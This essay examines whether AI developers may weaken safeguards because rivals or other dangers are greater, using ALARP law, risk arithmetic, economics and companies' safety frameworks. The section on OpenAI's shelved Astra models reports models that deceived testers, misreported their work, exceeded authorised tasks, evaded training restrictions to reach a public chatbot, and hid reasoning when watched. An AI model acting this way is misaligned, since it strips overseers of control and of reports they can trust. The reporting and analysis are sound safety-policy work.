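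Friederich suggests that if misuse is the greater danger, it may be better never to aim for AGI that obeys its operators, even as a first step. But Guest and colleagues call alignment work extremely valuable, and Nielsen denies wanting uncontrolled superintelligence. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung say that alignment techniques might be worth using even if they always made misuse more likely, depending on how much they changed the risks of misuse and takeover. They want researchers to look for ways to prevent a takeover without giving anyone fine control over an AI's behaviour. They also want safety tests to cover misuse by a model's designers and by people who steal it, as well as by its users.

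## The view that safeguards should stay whatever the other risks

People who hold this view accept that rivals, criminals and disease may be more dangerous than a developer's own model, but they don't think this entitles the developer to release the model without its safeguards. They want AI developers held to the same standard as a drug company, which can't excuse selling contaminated medicine by showing that its customers were likely to die of something else. They have several reasons for this, and someone could accept one without the others.

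### Answering for one's own harm

The moral argument for this view is that people are more responsible for harm they do themselves than for harm by others that they fail to prevent. In *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), the philosopher Bernard Williams imagines George, a chemist who badly needs work and hears of a job developing chemical and biological weapons. If he refuses, a more enthusiastic chemist will take it and push the research further. Someone who counts only total harm would tell George to accept. Williams thought this left out George's special responsibility for what he does himself. A developer considering whether to drop a filter because a rival will release something worse faces much the same choice.

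This argument also counts against excuses based on marginal risk. When five companies' models all give a poisoner the same instructions, each model adds no marginal risk, yet together the companies make the attack possible. If every company is responsible for what its own model does, the one whose model the poisoner used can't excuse itself on the grounds that the other four models offered the same instructions.

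The argument is weaker when the safeguard itself does harm. While Hugging Face was dealing with the attack in July 2026, American models refused to help analyse it, and the companies that set those filters bear some responsibility for the refusals. The moral argument also doesn't determine how much extra weight a developer should give to harm it causes itself. George might reasonably take the job if the other chemist's work was likely to start a war.

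### Checking a limit and checking a comparison

A fixed rule is easier to enforce. If a company promises that its filter will block 99 per cent of the dangerous requests in a certain test, an outsider can check by running the test. If it promises to keep the filter unless other risks are more important, the outsider also has to estimate those risks.

Small differences in such estimates can change the answer. For the company in the earlier example, suppose the competing risk is 0.5. The company should delay for six months if doing so would raise that risk by 5 per cent of its level, but not if it would raise it by 10 per cent. Nobody outside the company could show that the true figure was 5 and not 10, and probably nobody inside could either.

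Industries such as nuclear energy and transport already use marginal risk, but GovAI's policy brief *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* describes measuring it against one's competitors as unusual. As the brief points out, comparisons are useful because people can sometimes tell which of two risks is larger without knowing the probability of either. A fixed limit is easy to check only if it applies to something observable, such as a test score or the presence of a filter. A limit on the probability of catastrophe is at least as hard to check as a comparison.

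### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

A developer that estimates the value of its own safeguards has money at stake in the estimate. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) make this complaint about military AI in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, arguing that AI companies and some AI safety organisations use talk of an arms race with China and of "existential" risks to justify adopting AI quickly under weaker safety standards. They say these groups have taken over a decision that belongs to the public.

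Their main historical example is Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped found nuclear risk analysis. Starr proposed numerical limits on risk even during a real arms race with the Soviet Union. He wanted each person's risk of death from nuclear power to be no more than about 1 in 10,000 a year, similar to the everyday risks that people accept. His much stricter design target was about a hundredth of the smallest risk that natural hazards pose to everyone. Starr also thought that in a democracy, technical experts should estimate risks and society should decide which to accept.

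Khlaaf and Myers West add that weaker standards could damage national security. Enemies could exploit flaws in AI models that armed forces had adopted too quickly, and unreliable models could lead commanders into deadly mistakes. If they are right, the comparison with China doesn't justify dropping the safeguards, even for someone who cares only about total risk, because dropping them would also make the competing risk worse.

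Starr's figures applied to nuclear power stations, so they are a weaker precedent for weapons. Khlaaf and Myers West point out, though, that the American military has its own safety standard with thresholds for acceptable risk. A company's financial interest is a reason for somebody else to check its estimate of the danger from China, but it doesn't show that the danger is small. Khlaaf and Myers West regard existential risks as speculative, but many other supporters of fixed limits want them because they fear human extinction.

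Experts generally think that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds for advanced AI alone, according to *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), which asked 166 of them how far they agreed with 98 statements. Companies have also found it hard to keep to their own limits. The Business Times' *If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying us* reports that nine of the 12 leading AI companies had set thresholds for when a model required caution, then moved them as competition increased.

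### As low as reasonably practicable

British safety law requires employers to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), a rule that favours safeguards without requiring them at any price. The usual authority for what this means is *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 Court of Appeal case. A miner had died when part of an underground road collapsed, and the board argued that shoring up every road in its mines would cost too much.

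The board lost. Lord Justice Asquith explained that an employer has to weigh the risk against the money, time or trouble needed to avert it. The employer may leave out a safety measure only if that sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk. The employer must make this calculation before any accident happens, and has to prove the disproportion in court.

The judgment gives no figure for "grossly". British regulators have suggested multiplying the value of the risk removed by a disproportion factor of between 2 and 10, with higher factors for more serious risks. An employer must then adopt a measure if

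cost ≤ factor × value of the risk removed

Suppose a model has a 2 per cent chance each year of helping someone carry out an attack that does $5 billion of damage. The expected damage is $100 million a year. A filter that cut the chance to 0.5 per cent would reduce the expected damage by $75 million, to $25 million a year. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would favour the filter only if it cost less than that reduction. With a disproportion factor of 3, the company must add the filter unless it costs more than $225 million a year. It would have to pay for a $150 million filter, which an ordinary analysis would reject, but it could refuse a $300 million one.

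The rule therefore weighs costs, but it counts a dollar of the company's money only a third as much as a dollar of harm to other people. The company also bears the burden of proof. If it can't tell whether the filter would cost $150 million or $300 million, it hasn't shown gross disproportion and has to add the filter.

Engineers who apply the rule to AI also count the risks of not using AI. Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?*, consider a model that looks for faults in X-ray images of welds. Manual inspection costs £350 an image, while a missed fault could cause a pressure vessel to burst. They compare manual inspection, full automation and a mixed method where the model refers the most serious suspected faults to a human inspector. The best choice depends on how common faults are. For example, if every fault were a crack, the mixed method would beat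 manual inspection when more than about 87 per cent of welds were sound. The comparison assumes that human inspectors never make mistakes, which favours the existing practice of manual inspection.

Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, point out that even the worst bridge collapse won't kill a billion people, whereas leading AI developers talk about human extinction. At that scale, the ALARP rule almost never lets a developer omit a safeguard because of its cost. A safeguard that cut the chance of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point would save 8 million lives on average. Even if each life were valued at only $1 million, the developer would have to spend up to $24 trillion on it. No developer could reject such a safeguard as too expensive, so only another danger of similar size could justify leaving it out.

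### Absolute limits for AI

Some people would set a maximum risk and forbid any release that exceeds it. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts the development of AI, gives the example of allowing each company to create at most a 1 per cent existential risk per month. (An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or some equally permanent disaster.)

A company that stayed exactly at that limit of 1 per cent a month would create a risk of about 11 per cent over a year. Five such companies would together create a risk of about 45 per cent a year, if their risks were independent. For a person who would die in the disaster, even one company's yearly risk would be more than a thousand times Starr's upper limit for nuclear power. To keep the total from five companies within Starr's limit, each could create a risk of only about one in 600,000 a month. A limit for each company doesn't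 control total risk unless somebody also limits the number of companies or divides a total among them.

Nobody knows how to show that an advanced AI system meets a limit as strict as Starr's. *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases* criticises people who expect companies to produce rigorous arguments that their most dangerous systems are safe, and to behave very differently if they can't. Without such evidence, a strict limit would amount to a ban. Some supporters of the limit would welcome a ban, but they should say so, because its drawbacks are very different from those of a safety test.

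A limit on capability would be easier to enforce, because an inspector can test what a model can do more easily than how likely it is to end civilisation. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) discusses controlling when companies in a country may develop AI above a specified level of capability. But capability is only a rough guide to danger, so such a limit would sometimes hold back a safe model or let a dangerous one through.

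### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model failed the company's own standard. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model was more deceptive in tests than its predecessor and sometimes gave a false account of what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking with the user. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that it sometimes used outside tools even when this could be unsafe.

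The model was better than earlier ones at finishing difficult work. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between getting a model to persist and keeping it within its authority, so OpenAI did weigh usefulness when it set its standard. But Jain explained the decision by the model's own behaviour, as this view requires, and not by comparing the model with rivals' models.

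Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that in a separate incident on 20 September, a different OpenAI model that was supposed to be offline during training got around its restrictions and reached a public chatbot. A monitoring system raised the alarm within 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. It then suspended training and testing of its most powerful models until it had added precautions.

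After shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI said it would investigate why the model had become worse at staying within limits. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195* (2026). OpenAI had held back a major release because of a standard, despite strong competition, but the replacement came soon. The standard also partly served OpenAI's commercial interests, since customers don't want a model that lies about its work. So the case is much weaker evidence that a company would keep to its standard through a year's delay, or when the danger was mainly to people who weren't its customers.

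OpenAI had made a less cautious decision about an earlier Astra model. Rodriguez says in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that this model could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. GPT-6 Astra, the version released before GPT-6.1, had some plainly bad test results. According to Mint, the UK AI Security Institute found it more likely than two older OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. Unclear results are a separate problem, because a standard that stops only models that fail their tests will let through a model the tests can't measure. If OpenAI had carried the same burden of proof as the National Coal Board, the unclear results would have counted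 against release.

### When keeping the safeguard raises total risk

A rule of always keeping safeguards can lead to more deaths. The delay in the earlier example raises total risk by 1.75 percentage points when the competing risk is 0.5. A developer that delayed anyway would reduce its own chance of causing a catastrophe while increasing the overall chance that people suffer one.

The ALARP rule would reduce this problem if the developer treated the extra competing risk as a sacrifice, to set against the risk that the delay removes. With a disproportion factor F, and the other symbols as before, the developer would have to delay whenever the competing risk was at or below

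b = FD / (FD + k(1 − a + D))

| Disproportion factor | Highest competing risk at which the company must delay | Rise in total risk at that level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | none |
| 3 | 0.64 | 3.6 points |
| 10 | 0.85 | 6.5 points |

A factor of 1 gives the same result as the total-risk test. As the factor grows, the company has to delay at higher levels of competing risk, and the rule approaches an absolute one. The last column shows how much extra danger people could face because the company followed the rule.

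But this probably misuses *Edwards*. Asquith was comparing a miner's life with the board's money, time and trouble, not with the lives of other people. It makes more sense to subtract any new risk at its full value first, and then apply the factor to the financial cost. The company would then refuse the delay at a competing risk of 0.5, because the delay wouldn't reduce overall risk. It would still have to pay up to three times the value of any safeguard that did reduce overall risk. This version protects the public from a developer that puts profit first, but it no longer requires keeping safeguards whatever the other risks.

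Someone who relies on the moral ground can refuse to subtract the rival's harm in full, because the rival is responsible for it. This position is consistent, but it means accepting that more people may die so that the developer doesn't cause the deaths itself. That is hard to defend to the people at risk, who would presumably care more about surviving than about which company was to blame.

A better defence of fixed rules is that developers make mistakes when they judge each case separately. Suppose a company must decide in ten cases whether to drop a safeguard, and dropping it would lower total risk in two of them. Under a fixed rule, the company wrongly keeps the safeguard in those two. A company that is free to judge may get both right, but if self-interest leads it to drop the safeguard in three of the other eight, it makes three mistakes instead of two. Even someone who cares only about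 total risk could then prefer the rule, unless the two mistakes under the rule did much more harm than the other three.

Some of the strongest supporters of slowing down would make an exception in extreme cases. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then make a serious attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. If that fails and the Chinese government seems determined to race regardless, Lifland would resume development, but as slowly as possible without losing to China. The risk of losing to China would therefore affect the pace only after an attempt to reduce that risk had failed.

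An exception of this kind is open to abuse if the developer decides when it applies. An outside body could decide instead, and require the developer to show that the danger is real, that dropping the safeguard would reduce it, and that no narrower change would be enough. The body could also set a date for the safeguard to return unless the developer proved its case again. This process would be slow, and a developer facing an attack within days might need permission in advance for certain emergencies. But most of the decisions in this debate, such as whether to spend several months on extra training, leave time to ask for an exception.

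## How a safeguard's value changes as other risks grow

How a safeguard's benefit changes as other risks grow depends on how the risks are connected. If either of two independent risks could cause the catastrophe alone, the benefit of guarding against one falls linearly as the other grows. If the risks are connected in other ways, the benefit can rise, stay level or peak when the competing risk is moderate. A developer who asks for an exception because the world is dangerous is usually assuming that the benefit falls. If that assumption is wrong, the developer could drop a safeguard when it matters most.

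### Backup protections

Suppose an attacker can cause harm only if two protections fail. A company's filter has to let through a request for help with making a pathogen, and a laboratory supplier then has to fail to notice what the attacker is ordering. If the filter fails with probability a and the supplier's check with probability b, the chance of harm is ab. A safeguard that lowers a by D lowers the chance of harm by Db, so it helps more when the supplier's check is more likely to fail.

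With D = 0.05, the gain is 0.005 when b is 0.1 and 0.045 when b is 0.9, the reverse of the figures for independent risks. A better filter adds little when suppliers catch nearly every dangerous order, but it is almost the only protection left when they miss most of them. A developer would therefore be wrong to call its filter pointless because suppliers are careless.

Reliability engineers can handle both cases with a measure that the mathematician Z. W. Birnbaum proposed in 1969. They work out the chance that a whole system works if one component works, and subtract the chance that it works if that component fails:

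importance = P(system works if the component works) − P(system works if it fails)

A component's importance is the chance that it determines whether disaster occurs. When either risk alone is enough for disaster, controlling the target risk helps only if the competing risk doesn't strike, so the importance is (1 − b) − 0, or 1 − b. With a backup, the component matters only if the backup fails, so the importance is 1 − (1 − b), or b. Multiplying the importance by D gives the gain in each case.

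Many real safeguards combine the two. The filter backs up the supplier, but a war might kill the same people whatever either does. If the chance of such a war is w, the filter's gain is Db(1 − w), which rises as suppliers get worse and falls as war becomes more likely.

### How a peak can arise

One problem can also have both effects. Suppose that computer security is poor around the world, and let h measure how poor, from 0 to 1. To keep the arithmetic simple, let h be the chance that attackers using other companies' models cause a catastrophe, and also the chance that the developer's own model escapes its controls. A safeguard cuts by 0.2 the chance that an escaped model causes a catastrophe. It helps only if the model escapes and nobody else causes a catastrophe, so if these are independent at any given level of h,

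gain = 0.2h(1 − h)

| Level of the other risk | Either risk is enough | Both protections must fail | One problem does both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.180 | 0.020 | 0.018 |
| 0.3 | 0.140 | 0.060 | 0.042 |
| 0.5 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.050 |
| 0.7 | 0.060 | 0.140 | 0.042 |
| 0.9 | 0.020 | 0.180 | 0.018 |

(Every column uses a cut of 0.2.)

If the safeguard has a fixed downside of 0.03 on the same scale, it is worth adding only when h is between about 0.18 and 0.82. Below that range the model is unlikely to escape, and above it somebody else will probably cause a disaster anyway. Developers in the safer world and the more dangerous world would therefore both be right to withhold the safeguard. If security got worse, the developer in the safer world would have to reconsider, while the other would have even less reason to add it.

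Where the gain peaks depends on the model's chance of escaping even with perfect security elsewhere. If that chance were 20 per cent, the gain would be greatest at h = 0.375 instead of one half. If it were 50 per cent or more, the gain would only fall as h rose. A developer therefore needs to know both how bad the wider problem is and how much it affects its own model before claiming that its world is past the peak.

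A peak also appears if the chance of success follows an S-shaped logistic curve:

success = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here x is the amount by which safety efforts exceed the difficulty of the problem. The slope of this curve is p × (1 − p), where p is the chance of success, so it is steepest when p is 50 per cent. At that point, a safeguard that adds 0.2 to x raises the chance of success to 55 per cent. The same safeguard would raise a 90 per cent chance only to 91.7 per cent, and a 10 per cent chance only to 12 per cent.

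In this model, as competing risks push the chance of success down from 90 per cent, an extra safeguard becomes more valuable until the chance reaches 50 per cent, and less valuable after that. This conclusion depends on a logistic curve, which nobody has shown that AI safety follows. It also applies to absolute gains, not proportional ones. The same safeguard would raise a 1 per cent chance of success by about a fifth, to about 1.2 per cent, which is a much larger proportional gain than at even odds.

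Even odds also matter to people who dislike uncertainty. *The Value of Risk Reduction* (Crainich, Eeckhoudt and Hammitt, 2013) studies how much someone would pay to make a loss less likely. If the loss has probability p, the uncertainty about the outcome is proportional to p(1 − p). Reducing the risk therefore makes the outcome more certain when p is below one half, which a cautious person likes, and less certain when p is higher. But a cautious person also dislikes that paying for protection will leave them poorer if the loss happens anyway. Caution can therefore either raise or lower what they would pay.

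### Deployment that falls and then rises

*The Security Cost of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) presents an economic model of a firm deciding how widely to use an AI system and how much to spend on protecting it. The model produces a valley instead of a peak. Its main assumption is that firms give more capable systems more access to data and more power to act before they have controls that can contain them. A more capable system is therefore more productive, but also does more damage if attackers take it over.

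Let θ be the system's capability, λ the severity of losses from a breach, and μ how well the firm has organised itself to use AI. When λθ is above 1, it is worth paying for protection, and the most profitable level of deployment is

deployment = θ + μ + 1 − 2√(λθ)

If λ is above 1, deployment falls as capability grows until θ equals λ, and then rises. At first the extra security burden grows faster than the extra output, but the burden grows only with the square root of capability, so output eventually grows faster. The following table uses λ = 4 and μ = 4.

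| Capability | Best deployment | Security spending | Gain from cutting λ by 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 0.01 |
| 9 | 2 | 10 | 0.03 |
| 16 | 5 | 35 | 0.10 |

The last column is closest to a benefit curve, since cutting λ means containing breaches better, for instance by limiting which files the system can reach. This gain barely changes while deployment halves, and then the gain grows tenfold. The value of safeguards therefore need not follow the valley in deployment, and a firm that used less AI because of the danger would still benefit from better containment.

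The horizontal axis also differs from the one in the earlier examples, because capability brings the developer rewards as well as danger, while a rival's dangerous model brings it only danger. The firm in Choi's model maximises its own profit, so it ignores harm to outsiders, which Choi treats separately.

Choi cites a survey in which 74 per cent of organisations gave AI agents more privileges than they needed. This fits the main assumption but doesn't show that access grows with capability. The valley disappears if a firm can keep access fixed as its systems improve, or if better containment brings λ down to 1.

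### What people would pay to reduce one risk among several

Economists have argued for decades about whether someone in great danger should pay more or less to reduce one part of it. In a well-known puzzle, a person forced to play Russian roulette with a six-chamber gun can pay to remove one bullet. Most people would pay more to remove the only bullet than to remove one of four. Pratt and Zeckhauser (1996), in *Willingness to Pay and the Distribution of Risk and Wealth*, say that a rational person should pay more to remove one of four. The reason, known as the "dead-anyway" effect, is that someone who still faces three bullets has an even chance of dying, and money will be worth less to them if they die, so they give up less by spending it.

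The opposing "why bother" effect comes from *Background Risks and the Value of a Statistical Life* (Eeckhoudt and Hammitt, 2001). A person who removes one risk may not live to enjoy the benefit, because something else may kill them. If they care about what they leave to their heirs, a large background risk can greatly reduce what they would pay to remove the first risk, but a small one makes almost no difference.

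Both effects appear in one formula. Let p be the risk that the person could pay to reduce and q the background risk, so that if the two are independent the chance of survival is S = (1 − p)(1 − q). Let G be how much better it is for them to be alive than dead. An extra dollar is worth m to them if they live and n if they die. For a small reduction in p, the most they would pay per unit of risk is

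willingness to pay = (1 − q)G / (Sm + (1 − S)n)

The "why bother" effect is the factor of 1 − q in the numerator. The "dead-anyway" effect is in the denominator, where the expected value of a dollar falls as q rises, provided that n is smaller than m. If money is worthless to the person after death, n is zero and the factors of 1 − q cancel, so the background risk makes no difference to what they would pay.

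The result also depends on whether people treat the risks as independent. *Do We Really Understand the Age-VSL Relationship?* (Evans and Smith, 2006) examines how people think about several deadly risks at once. With two risks, people might imagine surviving one and then the other, as in the formula. Or they might imagine a single lottery in which they survive, die of one cause or die of the other, so that the chance of survival is 1 − p − q. In the single lottery, removing some of p adds the same amount to survival whatever q is, so there is no "why bother" effect, and people would pay more as q rises. The table shows all three cases, taking p as tiny and setting willingness to pay at 1 when there is no background risk.

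| Background risk q | Independent, money worthless after death | Independent, money worth half | Single lottery, money worth half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.05 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 1.82 |

When Evans and Smith tested the two interpretations on data from a survey of older Americans, neither fitted everyone.

Pratt and Zeckhauser also give an example in which willingness to pay rises and then falls as risk becomes more concentrated. In a population of 100, where one person will die on average, they consider how much people would pay in total to cut that risk by a sixth. Concentrating the risk on fewer people strengthens the "dead-anyway" effect, but each of them then has to pay more, and becoming poorer makes them less willing to spend. For a cut of a sixth, the total is highest when each person at risk has about a 73 per cent chance of dying.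 For a cut of a tenth, the total keeps rising as the risk becomes more concentrated, and for a cut of a quarter it keeps falling.

Breyer and Felder note in *Mortality Risk and the Value of a Statistical Life* (2005) that the "dead-anyway" effect depends on people being unable to use insurance to move money between the outcomes in which they live and die. With perfect insurance markets, someone with no heirs to provide for would still pay more for safety at higher risk, but because annuities would make them richer if they survived. An annuity pays out only if they live, so it costs less when they are less likely to collect. A parent who would lose large future earnings by dying and can't buy life insurance may instead spend less on safety as risk rises, keeping more money for the family because they would need it more if the parent died.

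No insurer could pay out after human extinction, so the results for perfect insurance apply only to smaller disasters. Pratt and Zeckhauser object to governments following the "dead-anyway" effect, because the taxpayers who fund a patient's medical care will still be alive if the patient dies. That objection doesn't apply if the catastrophe would also kill the taxpayers, since nobody would be left who could have used the money spent on prevention.

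This matters for developers who want to withhold a safeguard because it gains too little. The usual argument sets the shrinking gain, D(1 − b), against a fixed cost. But many costs of a safeguard, such as a less useful model, matter only if people survive to use it. Suppose that the safeguard uses up a fraction c of the benefits of surviving. The developer should then add it if

(1 − a + D)(1 − b)(1 − c) > (1 − a)(1 − b)

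The competing risk, b, cancels out. With a = 0.2 and D = 0.05, the safeguard is worth adding whenever c is below 5.9 per cent, whether b is 0.1 or 0.9.

A developer can still cite a large competing risk as a reason to withhold a safeguard if people bear the safeguard's cost before any catastrophe, or if the money would otherwise have paid for another safeguard. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) describes a related temptation. If extinction is likely, people do better to consume early, and so have less incentive to spend on preventing it. This makes sense for each person, but if everyone does it, extinction becomes more likely.

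### A survey of people facing several illnesses

*Willingness to Pay for Environmental Health Risk Reductions* (Dockins, Maguire and Simon, 2006), a review of this literature for the US Environmental Protection Agency, concluded that neither theory nor evidence settles whether people in greater danger would pay more to reduce a risk. One study of wages and later deaths supported a "dead-anyway" effect, in which they would pay more, but couldn't reliably estimate its size.

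*The Effect of Health Status on Willingness to Pay*, by DeShazo and Cameron, tests this more directly. They sent an online survey to 2,439 members of an American research panel. Of these, 79 per cent responded, and the analysis used answers from about 1,600 people aged 25 or over. Participants first rated their own risk from several threats, such as cancer, heart disease and traffic accidents, on a five-point scale. They then made five choices, each time picking one of two health programmes or neither. Each programme cut the risk of one described illness for a monthly fee. For most illnesses, it involved a yearly blood test, followed by drugs and lifestyle changes if needed.

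DeShazo and Cameron used these choices to estimate how much a 45-year-old earning $42,000 would pay for a tiny reduction in the risk of sudden death. As is standard, they scaled this up to an amount per death avoided.

| Person's rating of their other risks | Value of avoiding sudden death | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| One point below average | $6.42m | $4.20m to $9.31m |
| Average | $4.40m | $2.60m to $6.42m |
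| One point above average | $2.28m | $0.23m to $4.49m |

The value falls by nearly two-thirds between the top and bottom rows, which is consistent with the "why bother" effect. Having already had one other major illness lowered it much less, from $4.40 million to $4.05 million.

People may have had a simpler reason for paying less. The survey offered programmes for two illnesses at a time, so somebody worried about their heart might sensibly pay for the heart programme and refuse the one for cancer. DeShazo and Cameron describe people as shifting their spending towards the risks that seem largest to them. A developer with a limited safety budget might do the same, which would justify buying a different safeguard but not going without one.

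The survey also can't rule out that the value rises and then falls as other risks grow, because its statistical model allows only a steady rise or a steady fall. Participants may have adjusted the probabilities they were given to match their own beliefs, and DeShazo and Cameron acknowledge that they can't separate this from a change in values. The University of Oregon's page for *The effect of health status on willingness to pay* lists the project as suspended. The results are some evidence that people pay less to reduce one risk when they fear others more, but little evidence of how much a safeguard is worth.

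### Risks that return every century

So far, each risk has struck at most once. If humanity faces new dangers in every century, surviving this century is worth less, because a later danger may destroy what people saved. The philosopher David Thorstad explores this in *High risk, low reward*, which challenges the claim that making human extinction even slightly less likely would be by far the best use of limited resources. Harris explains this claim in *Summary*. Many people who make it also believe that extinction is quite likely, and Thorstad argues that this belief undermines the claim.

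In the simplest version, every century that humanity survives has the same value, v, and every century carries the same risk of extinction, r. The chance of surviving the next n centuries is (1 − r)^n, so the expected value of the future is

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

Now remove a fraction f of this century's risk and leave later centuries alone. The chance of surviving this century rises from 1 − r to 1 − r + fr, and the value of the future becomes v(1 − r + fr)/r. Subtracting the original value leaves

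gain = fv

The level of risk cancels out, so removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth a tenth of one century, and removing all of it is worth only one century, whether the risk is 2 per cent or 50 per cent. When the risk is higher, removing a tenth of it saves more percentage points, but the future saved is shorter in the same proportion.

The benefit curve is flat here only because the safeguard removes a fixed fraction of all the risk. A safeguard against one danger may instead remove a fixed number of percentage points, in which case its value falls steeply as total risk grows. The last column below shows the gains if the danger is temporary and falls to 0.1 per cent per century after this century. Gains are measured in centuries' worth of value.

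| Risk this century | Remove a tenth of it | Remove one percentage point | Remove a tenth, if later risk is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 10% | 0.1 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 20% | 0.1 | 0.05 | 20 |
| 50% | 0.1 | 0.02 | 50 |

If the danger is temporary, a higher risk now makes removing a tenth of that risk more valuable. Thorstad regards this "time of perils" view as the best way to defend the huge value of preventing extinction, but doubts that risk will fall far enough. Anyone who withholds a safeguard because the world is dangerous needs to say how long they expect the danger to last, because large risks in this century alone affect the safeguard's value very differently from large risks in every century.

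If the value of each century grows in proportion to its number, so that the tenth is worth ten times the first, the gain becomes fv/r, which falls as risk rises even for a safeguard that removes a fixed fraction of the risk. Muñoz Morán's *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation* extends the model to more complicated patterns of risk and growth, and to safeguards whose effects fade over time.

In *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critic of Thorstad argues that the long-run risk of extinction may be much lower than people assume. A common figure, from the economist Nicholas Stern, is 0.1 per cent a year, or about 10 per cent a century. Another economist, Yew-Kwang Ng, thinks this is at least ten times too high. At Stern's figure, removing one percentage point of this century's risk is worth about a tenth of a century. If the long-run risk is a tenth of that, the same reduction is worth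 about one century. Someone who finds the two figures equally believable should average these values, which gives a little over half a century. Uncertainty about the long-run risk therefore favours keeping the safeguard, because the safer futures contribute most of the expected value.

### Evidence from heart patients

Doctors have found something like a peak in practice. An implanted defibrillator detects a deadly heart rhythm and stops it with an electric shock, but can't prevent death from other causes. The MADIT-II trial randomly assigned 1,232 people with hearts weakened by an earlier heart attack to receive a defibrillator or only the usual treatment. Over an average of 20 months, the device cut the death rate by 31 per cent.

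Goldenberg and colleagues (2008), in *Risk Stratification for Primary Implantation of a Cardioverter-Defibrillator*, later studied which of these patients had benefited. They counted how many of five warning signs each patient had, including age over 70, poor kidney function and worse heart failure symptoms. They put patients with severe kidney disease in a separate group.

| Patients | Number | Deaths without the device | Change in death rate with it |
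|---|---|---|---|
| No warning signs | 345 | 8% | 4% lower, could be chance |
| One or more warning signs | 786 | 28% | 49% lower |
| Severe kidney disease | 60 | 43% | none |

This is probably because sicker patients have more dangerous rhythms for the device to stop, but are also more likely to die from something it can't treat. In the computer security example, one problem likewise raises both the target risk and the competing risk.

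The evidence that the device's benefit falls for the sickest patients is weak. That group had only 60 patients, so the device could have helped or harmed them considerably without the trial showing it. Goldenberg and colleagues also built their score from the trial's own data, which can make differences between groups look larger than they are.

The shape also depended on the length of follow-up. After eight years, the same study's patients with no warning signs had clearly benefited from the device too, because they had had more time to develop a dangerous rhythm. The highest-risk patients still showed little benefit, so only the left side of the peak largely disappeared. A developer that judged a safeguard over its first few months might similarly drop it as unnecessary before the danger had time to appear.

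### Measuring the curve for AI

Nobody appears to have measured a benefit curve for an AI safeguard. Developers measure how well a safeguard works under one set of conditions, for example by finding the share of harmful requests that a filter blocks. These measurements help them estimate D, but they don't show how the safeguard's value changes as other dangers grow.

Researchers could measure part of a curve for protections that back each other up. They could run simulated attacks with and without a filter, at several strengths of the other defences, and count how many succeed each time. If the filter is a backup, it should prevent more attacks as the other defences get weaker.

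A team would need to test more than two levels of the other risk. In the computer security example, the safeguard gains 0.032 at both h = 0.2 and h = 0.8. If the team tested only those two levels, it would conclude that the other risk made no difference and miss the peak of 0.05 between them.

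## Whether rivals' risks stay fixed when a developer relaxes its safeguards

If a developer drops a safeguard because its rivals lack it, the rivals may then drop other safeguards of their own. Several AI companies nevertheless allow for such a step in their safety frameworks, the published policies on which safeguards they apply at each level of capability. Thirteen organisations had a framework by October 2025, and GovAI found that at least six of them explicitly or implicitly judged their own models partly by what competitors' models could already do.

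### What the companies have promised

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2*, published in April 2025, has the most detailed clause allowing a developer to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities and no comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and conclude that relaxing its safeguards "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". It must also announce the change, remain more protective than the other developer and share information to back this up. Under these conditions, OpenAI could still lower its safeguards almost to the other developer's level.

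In its February 2025 framework, Google DeepMind said its adoption of safety measures "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". The company removed this sentence in September 2025 but kept a narrower one that lets it lower the security around a model if publicly available models with weaker security can do much the same things. This is reasonable where theft is concerned, since a thief gains little by stealing a model when similar ones are easy to get.

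Meta treats a model as critically risky only if a catastrophe "would not occur without this particular model". Read literally, this test would exempt both of two equally dangerous models, because an attacker who lost access to one could use the other. GovAI finds it unclear how Meta applies the test.

Anthropic's position has changed the most. In 2023 it committed to pausing if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. It made an exception only for an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe, and said it would consult governments first. In October 2024 it widened the exception to cover any rival about to pass one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards. If it used this exception, Anthropic would acknowledge the overall risk and press the American government to act.

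In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the pause commitment. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company used to plan strict future safeguards, which it would relax if rivals didn't adopt similar ones. Now it plans weaker ones and will strengthen them if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. It kept its existing safeguards, including its filters against chemical and biological weapons, and promises to maintain them whatever its competitors do.

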